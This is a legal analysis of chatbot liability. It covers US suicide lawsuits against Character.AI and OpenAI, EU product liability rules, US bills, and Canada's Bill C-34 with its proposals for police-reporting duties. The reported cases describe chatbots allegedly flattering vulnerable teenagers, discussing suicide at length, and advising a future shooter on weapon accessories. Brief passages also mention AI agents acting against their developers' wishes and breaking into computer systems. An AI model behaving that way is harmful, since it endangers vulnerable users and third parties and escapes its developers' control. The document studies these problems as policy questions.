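In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He became attached to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents saw him withdraw from normal life, took him to a therapist, and in February 2024 confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged final messages with the chatbot and shot himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024.

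*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the main ruling in the case, sets out the facts as Garcia alleged them. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google. Employees there warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text, and in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left and launched Character.AI about a year later. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

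If this is true, the founders had heard at their previous employer about a danger similar to the one Garcia blames for her son's death. But a general worry that people read too much into a chatbot's words is not the same as knowing that a teenager might kill himself. A jury would have had to decide whether that worry was enough to require a warning.

Judge Anne Conway let almost all the claims proceed in May 2025. The defendants argued that the failure-to-warn claim should fail because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son Sewell's use of technology or routinely read warnings. Conway accepted that a plaintiff who ignores a label cannot blame its contents, but she knew of no authority requiring Garcia to allege that she had heeded warnings in the past. Conway found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought other help if she had known of the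 dangers.

That allegation was believable, because the therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the problem. With a warning, the parents could at least have corrected the therapist. The defendants could have answered at trial that the parents had taken the phone away and Sewell had got it back.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Garcia had pointed to Google's internal reports on the dangers of its models, and Conway held that these could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective.

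In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the companies agreed in principle to settle it along with other families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were not public and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Conway ruled on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, so no court has determined what the defendants knew.

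### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes failure-to-warn claims under both strict liability and negligence.

The parents say OpenAI knew what was happening in Adam's conversations. Its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times, by the complaint's count. Although these figures don't show that any employee read the messages, they make it hard for OpenAI to say it could not have known that vulnerable users were talking to ChatGPT in this way.

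The parents also rely on OpenAI's written instructions for its models. TIME reported that in July 2022 these instructions required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. By May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, they said that it "should not change or quit the conversation", though it must not encourage self-harm. A notice from the family's side, also titled *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), says that OpenAI removed its suicide safeguards twice to increase engagement, and that the case is now about intentional misconduct rather than recklessness.

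The instructions alone do not prove this. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, so OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the conversation going. Internal messages about why it made the change would be much better evidence of motive. A knowable risk is enough for the strict liability claim, although TIME wrote that the family's lawyers must prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. They may well need that proof to win punitive damages.

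In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, grouped the Raines' suit with others from San Francisco and Los Angeles (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He stayed the 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Four more suits followed in San Francisco on 14 October, and Tech Justice Law, which helped bring them, expects them to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One involves Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son died. At the start of December the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

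Social media cases give some idea of what a jury might do. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that in March 2026 New Mexico and California courts returned verdicts holding prominent platforms liable for harm to minors. Those cases also concerned products that allegedly kept young people hooked, but the platforms mostly showed them other people's posts, so a chatbot company has less room to blame somebody else for the content.

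### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. Courts developed it for things like cars and water heaters, and they have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the book's contents were not a product and the publisher had no duty to check them.

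Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to use human mannerisms. She also complained about what the characters said, but the court reasoned that those exchanges were possible only because of the app's design.

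The distinction works well for age checks but badly for the Raines' central claim, that ChatGPT was too agreeable and too willing to discuss suicide. Those tendencies are design choices because OpenAI's training produced them, yet they appear only in words. A court that draws the line too strictly would leave a chatbot's most important feature outside product law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the Florida ruling as a "significant shift in judicial thinking," which seems a little strong for one trial judge's preliminary decision that does not bind California's courts.

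A victim who loses this argument could still claim ordinary negligence. Conway found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI, and that they were in a position to control that risk. She found this even though Garcia cited no authority for treating control of the app as equivalent to custody of Sewell, which Garcia conceded the defendants did not have.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

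Conway's ruling doesn't mention Section 230, which gives companies immunity for content created by other people. The statute doesn't protect a company that helped create the content, and a chatbot composes its own replies. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) therefore calls it the "most sensible reading" that generative AI falls outside the immunity. A company could argue that its model only rearranges material from its training data and the user's prompts, but that argument would be hard to sustain for a reply that no other person wrote.

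A failure-to-warn claim may avoid Section 230 even when other people's content is involved. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to rape. A federal appeals court let a victim sue for failure to warn, because the site could have posted a warning without changing anything its users had written. But the same court rejected a warning claim in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) because it thought the alleged duty came from the app's role in publishing users' content. Plaintiffs do best if they can point to something the company knew about its own system.

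The First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, is a more serious obstacle. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model count as speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises her for performing only a "cursory analysis". FIRE has a point, since people plainly get ideas from chatbots. If other courts agree with FIRE, companies will cite cases like the one about the mushroom encyclopedia.

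Failure-to-warn claims should survive a free-speech defense better than claims about an AI system's content. The plaintiff objects to the lack of a warning, which the company could have given without censoring any of the system's replies. American courts have long allowed the law to require factual statements about a product's dangers. A company could still argue that the court was forcing it to endorse a disputed scientific claim, so much would depend on how strong the evidence of danger was at the time.

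### The user's own conduct

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company said its terms barred him from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent or for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, the user's share of the fault reduces the award. OpenAI had built software to detect messages about self-harm, so it can hardly call such messages unforeseeable. ChatGPT's suggestions that Adam seek help are more useful to OpenAI's defense because they are evidence of an effort to protect him. But ChatGPT told him that he was in danger, not that it might be making things worse, and the suggestions didn't reach his parents.

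### Getting the company's documents

The company holds most of the proof in these cases. It knows what its tests found, how many users complained, how often its safeguards failed in long conversations, and whether engineers proposed a safer version. Victims need the information the company should have disclosed to prove that there was a danger to warn about, so those harmed by a company that stayed silent start with the least proof.

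American procedure gives plaintiffs some help in getting evidence that a company has withheld. Through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, they can demand emails, test results and safety reviews, and question employees under oath. If the company destroys relevant documents after it should have expected a suit, the judge can let the jury assume that they were damaging. The California cases against OpenAI have been grouped, which also allows shared discovery, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) explains, so one family need not bear the whole cost of getting documents from the company.

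Judges can act quickly when someone is in danger. In the California stalking case, Judge Harold Kahn gave OpenAI only a few days to hand the accused man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

But in federal court a plaintiff must usually show that her claim is plausible before she can get much evidence from the company. Until then she has to rely on public information and any records she already has. When Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate about her son, she cited podcast interviews that Shazeer had given. The Raines had Adam's conversations and OpenAI's published guidelines. A family without the chat logs, suing a company that publishes little about its models, might lose before it could request the company's internal emails.

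The public also learns less from discovery than the plaintiff does. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential until trial, and the documents can stay confidential if the case settles. Garcia's lawyers may have learned a good deal about what Google and Character Technologies knew, but other parents have learned little of it from the court record.

### The EU's new rules on liability and evidence

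The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) resolves several of these disputes in the victim's favour. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation, including for medically recognised psychological harm. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

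The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has no separate failure-to-warn claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider the product's instructions and warnings when deciding this. The victim does not have to show that the maker knew of the danger. The maker usually has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it was unaware of the defect.

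The rules on evidence matter most for withheld information. A victim who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must then presume that the product is defective in any of these cases:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
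- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

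A company that refuses to open its files therefore risks losing on the point it wanted to hide. American judges can already penalise a party for defying a discovery order, so the change is greater in Europe, where many courts have traditionally given claimants little access to an opponent's documents. European awards are likely to be far smaller than American ones, because the directive compensates victims but does not provide for punitive damages.

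In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Europeans suing an AI company for carelessness, rather than for a defective product, must therefore rely on national law, including its rules on access to evidence.

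### The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked why the law should treat the two differently (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill would define AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue for failure to warn, defective design and breach of express warranty. According to the sponsors' summary, individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

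The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product. According to Mondaq, it would also rule out arguments for Section 230 immunity and let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect when the harm is of a kind such defects ordinarily cause. That inference resembles one of the EU's presumptions and would help victims without access to the company's internal information. But Congress could not remove the First Amendment defence by statute.

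The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* says the bill would apply to any suit that begins after it becomes law, even over earlier harm. According to the National Law Review, this could be unfair to companies and raise constitutional problems. That objection is stronger for the new grounds of liability than for failure to warn, which was already a recognised claim when these companies released their chatbots. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill.

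The CLAIM Act is still a draft, which House Democrat Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The LEAD Act fits the Raines' situation, in which a product harms its user, while Trahan's draft is aimed more at third parties such as the owner of a computer system that an agent breaks into, who never bought the product or saw its warnings.

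The need for such a law is greater because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that existing American law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports. (Hawley also has a separate bill with Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents.)

### Would liability make companies more open?

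Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual economic argument that a company that must pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and fix them before release. Suppose $5 million spent on a safeguard and a clear warning would prevent $20 million of harm. A company that must compensate every victim will spend the $5 million, but one that bears none of the harm saves money by doing nothing.

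This calculation fails if the company can hide the danger. If it hides the danger so well that victims recover only a tenth of their losses, it expects to pay $2 million, and doing nothing is profitable again. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. One remedy is to raise the award to make up for the cases in which the company escapes liability, which is a standard economic justification for punitive damages. Disclosure orders address the problem more directly by making liability harder to escape.

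However, liability can also penalize companies for studying their products' dangers. A company that studies how its chatbot affects suicidal teenagers creates documents that plaintiffs will quote in court, as happened with Google's internal research in Garcia's case. Holding companies liable for knowable risks is meant to stop them from choosing ignorance, but it is harder to prove what a company should have known than what its own report says, so a cautious lawyer might still prefer that the company not write the report.

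A company that publishes its safety findings is safer from a failure-to-warn claim than one that keeps them private, because a clear public warning is a defence. In a design-defect claim, the same publication may help the plaintiff. Lawmakers who want companies to investigate could give some legal protection to research that companies publish promptly, while leaving them liable for research they withhold.

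Arnold considered making developers strictly liable for the misuse of models that criminals steal or that developers release openly for anyone to download. He warned that imposing this liability only for stolen models could encourage developers to release their models openly, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen." But extending it to openly released models could burden small developers whose work benefits others. He suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers or letting developers apply for protection from it.

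Other critics worry that liability could threaten useful products. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. A federal policy framework summarised in The Fulcrum would have Congress avoid open-ended liability and protect developers when third parties misuse their tools.

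Liability seems unlikely to destroy the AI industry, given how much investors have put into it. Companies are more likely to stop chatbots from discussing suicide at all, which could leave some people with nobody to talk to. This is a better objection to broad design liability than to failure-to-warn claims, because a warning lets the company keep selling the product and lets parents decide whether their child should use it. Companies could respond by warning about everything, but parents would then learn to ignore the notices. A useful warning has to focus on the few dangers that the company has good evidence for.

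## What would a law requiring companies to report dangerous users have to say?

The Tumbler Ridge families now have to argue in court over whether OpenAI had a duty to tell anyone about the shooter. A statute could settle that question in advance. It would have to specify which companies it covers, what a company must know before the duty applies, and how serious and imminent the threat must be. It would also have to specify who receives the report, how soon, and the penalty for failing to report. Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, touches on nearly all of these points but would not require companies to report dangerous users.

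### What Bill C-34 requires of chatbot companies

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is the text as introduced. Its short title is the Safe Social Media Act, but it also regulates any "chatbot service", meaning an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet;
- people in Canada can reach it through a public website or app;
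- it answers users conversationally, in an adaptive and human-like way;
- a user could, over repeated exchanges, use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy;
- its developer or operator has not fully scripted its replies.

ChatGPT almost certainly qualifies. The fourth condition depends on what people can do with the system, so OpenAI could not avoid it by saying that it built a general assistant rather than a companion. The duties apply only to services with more users than a threshold the cabinet has yet to set, and to smaller chatbots that the cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk of harm.

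The operator of such a service has a "duty to act responsibly", which the bill defines as compliance with a list of specific sections. The operator must take adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot will produce harmful content, such as incitement to violence, or engage in harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour includes posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, and encouraging suicide or serious violence. The operator must also give users a way to flag such content or behaviour and a person to contact.

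MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) calls this obligation a duty of care. It differs from the duty of care in a negligence claim because a regulator enforces it and the bill gives victims no right to sue over a breach. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (1983) that breaking a statute is not in itself a civil wrong, though it can be evidence of negligence.

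The crisis rule in section 51 is the closest the bill comes to dealing directly with someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm herself or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation. It must then direct her to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets her talk to a person, but the rule doesn't require anyone else to be told what she wrote.

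Thoughts of suicide are enough to trigger the rule, but for violence the user must express an intention. In the spring of 2025 Van Rootselaar wrote that she sometimes thought about "doing bad things" but hadn't. OpenAI could argue that this was a thought, not an intention, so on a strict reading the rule might not have applied to the message that now looks most alarming.

### Guidelines on referral

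Section 17 requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The guidelines must also cover what information to send and how to send it. The Commission must consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

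The word "should" matters because the bill penalises breaches of its provisions, regulations and the Commission's orders, but not of guidelines. The Commission can order a company to comply with the Act, but ignoring a guideline does not breach the Act. The bill also does not create a new permission to disclose users' messages to police. A company making a referral would still rely on the exceptions in PIPEDA, although the guidelines would make it easier to show that it had acted reasonably.

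The bill does require each operator to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission describing the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify police. The plan must also say how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The operator must publish the plan without the circumstances or anything else that could prejudice an investigation, and it may leave out confidential technical information. Some companies may try to use that exception to keep their criteria secret. Even so, the public would probably learn more than it does now. Cheon and colleagues examined the policies of six major companies and found that none discloses the facts that trigger a referral to police.

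The plan must also summarise any research the operator has done on features of its chatbot that pose a risk of significant physical or psychological harm. This could reveal product hazards, and making a false statement to the Commission is an offence.

The Commission might be able to turn the guidelines into a duty on its own. Section 52 lets it make regulations on the measures operators must take when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the ordinary meaning of "measures" includes calling the police. But a court would probably hesitate to read the section that way. The bill requires the Commission to consult the privacy commissioner on the referral guidelines but not on section 52 regulations, which suggests that its drafters did not expect those regulations to make operators send private messages to police.

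Section 128 also leaves open whether referral should be mandatory. The minister must start a review within three years of the section coming into force. The resulting report, due within a year of the review's end, must recommend whether to require operators to notify police, so Parliament might not consider such a duty until the early 2030s.

The guidelines could have a legal effect sooner, through negligence law. If OpenAI ignored a guideline and someone died, the family's lawyers would cite the guideline as evidence of what a reasonable company does. But the bill could also hinder victims, because it makes information that a company has designated as confidential inadmissible in most court proceedings unless the Commission discloses it. Judges would probably apply this only to the Commission's copy, since otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing document out of court by submitting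 it to the Commission. The drafters could easily make that limit explicit.

### Where the bill stands

The House debated the bill over three days in October, and the bill then went to the heritage committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The text, including section 17, is therefore still as Miller introduced it.

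Miller told the committee that he was "open to amendments", and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Debate there has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the definition of hate speech, and addictive design. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, asked MPs to list subjects that every safety plan must address, including addictive design and "interactive safeguards". A duty to report dangerous users is not among the main proposals MediaPolicy.ca describes.

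After the committee stage, the full House and the Senate must still approve the bill, and the cabinet would then choose when each part takes effect. Geist notes that Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, cited government estimates that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and produce its first rules or guidance. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes the changes as "several years away".

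Another bill is possible. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

### Mandatory referral or safer design?

British Columbia has been the most prominent advocate of mandatory reporting. When the bill appeared, the province welcomed its design standards but said the bill fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had asked for, particularly for credible threats of violence (Government of British Columbia (2026)). In September, its attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal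 Code change* (2026).

The case for a mandatory rule is that OpenAI had a voluntary one in June 2025 and didn't make the referral. Companies have a reason to set a high threshold for reporting users, because reporting has drawbacks for them and staying silent usually has none. A national rule would also stop the threshold from varying between companies or changing whenever one of them revises its policy.

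The federal government chose to concentrate on prevention. In its news release, the Government of Canada (2026) said that very few laws require online services to prevent harm. The digital rights group OpenMedia also wants platforms to be safe by design, and supports the bill's duty of care but not surveillance of users (*Fix Bill C-34*). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, thinks the government must do more about chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter users (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

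Unlike referral, design rules can help with dangerous users whom nobody at the company has noticed. A chatbot designed to refuse to feed violent fantasies does so in every conversation, whether or not a reviewer is reading. But design rules do not address what most troubled the senators, OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about messages its staff had already read by June 2025.

Some critics think the bill already goes too far in pushing companies to refer users to police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor conversations and disclose more of them to police. The argument about monitoring is sound. Although the bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses an intention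 to kill unless software checks what every user writes. The argument about disclosure is weaker, since the bill sets no fine for failing to refer a user.

Parliament could add a narrow reporting duty without removing anything from the bill, because mandatory referral is compatible with design duties. Making the duty narrow enough is harder. Laidlaw told The Logic that a badly set threshold could either expose intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion or fail to stop the next tragedy.

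### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has had a general duty of this kind since February 2024. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies when a hosting provider learns of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't identify that state, it must inform the authorities where it is based or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

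Whether this duty applies to chatbots depends on whether they provide "hosting", which the Act defines as storing information provided by a user at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps past conversations so that users can return to them, and it stores files they upload, which looks like hosting. OpenAI could answer that its service is generating replies and that storage is incidental. The hosting argument is stronger for saved conversations than for temporary chats, but it would be odd if the duty to report a planned murder depended on that setting. No court appears to have decided whether chatbots count as hosting.

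Treating ChatGPT's search function as a search engine would not bring it under Article 18 either. The Act has special rules for very large search engines, but Article 18 applies only to hosting providers.

Article 18 did not cover the Tumbler Ridge case because neither the user nor her victims were in Europe. If she had lived there, and if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether it suspected that a violent crime was likely. Investigators who thought the threat was credible probably did suspect this, though a manager who saw disturbing fantasies and no plan could say he did not. Article 18 does not require the crime to be imminent, as OpenAI's own threshold did, so the company could not have cited a lack of imminence as a reason not to report.

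Germany also has an older rule for individuals. Section 138 of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while there is still time to prevent it and fails to tell the authorities or the intended victim. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a much harsher penalty than any in the Digital Services Act. But the rule is narrower, because it doesn't cover violent thoughts without a plan.

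No American state appears to have enacted a comparable duty for chatbot companies. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services, but neither state requires operators to call the police about a user who may attack others. Some states require ordinary people to report serious crimes. Ohio makes it an offence to know that a felony "has been or is being committed" and knowingly fail to report it, and Texas requires people who witness certain violent felonies to report them. Neither rule applies to an attack that has not yet happened.

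### Which companies, and what must they know?

Bill C-34's minimum number of users makes sense for paperwork such as safety plans, which would burden a small firm, but less so for a duty to report a threat that somebody has already read, since calling the police takes little effort. A size limit also leaves a gap when users move to an exempt service. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar announced in the autumn of 2025 that she would use another company's model. It would make little sense to exempt a small chatbot company that welcomed users banned elsewhere.

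The law should also say who reports when one company runs an app and another supplies the model behind it. Under the bill, the operator is whoever runs the service, so a company running a therapy app built on OpenAI's technology would presumably be responsible for the app's users. But OpenAI's software might be what flags a threatening message. A sensible rule would require whichever company discovers the threat to report it, or at least to alert the other. When someone downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, no company sees the conversation, so there is no one the law could require to report it.

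The drafters must then define when a company knows a user is dangerous, without rewarding companies for not reviewing messages or making them monitor everyone. If the duty begins only when an employee reads a message, a company can avoid it by employing fewer reviewers. If it begins when the software flags a message, companies would have to report thousands of jokes and short stories.

A better rule would require a trained person to review the most serious flags within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, and would apply the referral duty to what that person finds. The company would then gain nothing by leaving messages unopened. It could still set its software to flag very little, so the regulator would need to test the software's sensitivity periodically. The rule would add less monitoring than it seems to, because the crisis rule already requires chatbots to recognise users who intend to kill.

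The plaintiffs allege that executives overruled OpenAI's investigators. To address this, a statute could give the decision whether to refer a user to a named person with experience of assessing threats, and require written reasons whenever the company overrules a recommendation to refer. Bill C-34 does neither. It requires operators to keep the records needed to check their compliance with its duties, but referral isn't one of those duties, so a company might keep no record of why it didn't refer a user.

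### Three thresholds and the June 2025 account

In most cases, whether a company must report a user would depend on where the law sets the threshold. Testing a threshold on Van Rootselaar's account requires ignoring what happened later. In June 2025 the reviewers had messages about gun violence that were serious enough for a ban, but there is no public evidence that the messages mentioned a target or a date.

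| Referral threshold | What the reviewers would have needed | Would it have forced a report in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| "Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (OpenAI's rule at the time) | Grounds to take the threat seriously and to think that an attack might come soon | Probably not, unless "imminent" means only that there is a sense of urgency |
| A credible threat of death or serious injury, imminent or not (close to British Columbia's request) | Grounds to take the threat seriously | Yes, if the investigators reached the conclusion the plaintiffs allege; otherwise open to dispute |
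| "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury (the wording in Bill C-34's guidelines section, if it were a duty) | Specific facts pointing to a possibility of serious violence | Almost certainly |

Reasonable suspicion is a very low threshold. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable suspicion concerns possibilities, whereas reasonable grounds to believe concern probabilities. A witness on Bill C-22, which deals with the authorities' access to data, called reasonable suspicion "the lowest threshold that our legal system recognizes", according to a House of Commons of Canada transcript. Bill C-34 lowers the threshold further by requiring suspicion of a "risk" rather than of a crime, so a possibility of a possibility might be enough. A legal duty to report at this threshold would have covered Van Rootselaar, along with a great many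 people who would never hurt anyone.

The Commission doesn't have to recommend a referral in all those cases. Section 17 requires it to set out the circumstances in which companies should report such content, so it could confine its advice to threats that are specific, repeated or accompanied by access to weapons. To turn section 17 into a duty, legislators would therefore need to put some of those narrower circumstances in the statute as well as replace "should" with "must".

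Replacing suspicion with belief could make the threshold too high. If a company had to report only users it believed would probably kill someone, it would rarely have to report anyone, because even users who look dangerous usually don't kill. The law should require a report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a serious risk. The company would then need solid evidence of the danger, but wouldn't have to predict an attack.

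Of the three thresholds, a credible threat that need not be imminent seems the best starting point. It would have required OpenAI to act on its investigators' alleged conclusion, and imminence could still determine how fast the company must report. Drafters could also list factors to consider, such as a named target, access to weapons, past violence, or an attempt to return after a ban. A case would not have to involve every factor, because someone planning an attack may leave out the target and date, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

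Later messages could have met a stricter test. ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). Practical questions about weapons from someone the company had banned over violence might have suggested an attack was getting closer. But OpenAI says it found her second account only after the shooting, so a referral duty based on what it knew would not have covered messages on that account.

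### Who receives the report, and how soon?

Bill C-34 designates the RCMP to receive referrals. This would have worked in Tumbler Ridge, which the RCMP polices, but Ontario and Quebec have their own provincial forces and most large cities have their own police. A single national contact is still useful, because a company in San Francisco should not have to work out which Canadian police force covers a user's address. The law would need to require the RCMP to pass each report to the local force promptly and record what happened to it. Otherwise a company could comply with the law and its report might still never reach the local police.

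If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a Canadian duty could also conflict with American law by requiring companies to give the RCMP messages that they may disclose only to American authorities. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American statute, lets the United States make agreements under which its companies may answer foreign governments' orders, but these agreements don't cover referrals that companies make on their own initiative. Until Congress adds an exception, a Canadian statute could let companies meet their duty by reporting to the FBI and asking it to forward the information, while giving the RCMP whatever account details American law allows.

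Article 18 sets no deadline beyond "promptly", which leaves room for dispute over any delay. Bill C-34, by contrast, normally gives a social media company 24 hours to make intimate images inaccessible if the company suspects that someone posted them without consent. A reporting duty could require immediate contact when an attack seems imminent and allow a day or two in other cases, so a specialist has time to review the conversation.

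The report should include the messages that caused concern, enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether the user was joking or writing fiction, and any information about identity, location and weapons. Sending the whole chat history would reveal a lot about the user and could make the important lines hard to find. Police who need more of the history can ask a judge for it.

### Penalties and enforcement against foreign companies

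The cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members to the Digital Safety Commission. The Commission could compel witnesses and documents, send inspectors and order companies to comply. It could fine a company that broke the Act up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of C$20 billion would risk a penalty of C$600 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A company that defied a Commission order or lied to the Commission could also face prosecution and a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. In either case, the company would have a defence if it had exercised due diligence.

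These penalties are large enough to influence even OpenAI, and an amendment creating a referral duty could apply them to breaches of that duty. The due diligence defence would suit the duty well because it would protect a company that had trained its reviewers and followed a sound process but made an honest misjudgement. A company whose executives overruled the reviewers to protect its image would have trouble using the defence.

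Imposing a penalty on a foreign company would be fairly easy. The Commission would send a notice of violation, and if the company did not pay, object or settle, the bill would deem it to have committed the violation. The Commission could then register the unpaid debt with the Federal Court, where it would have the same effect as a judgment.

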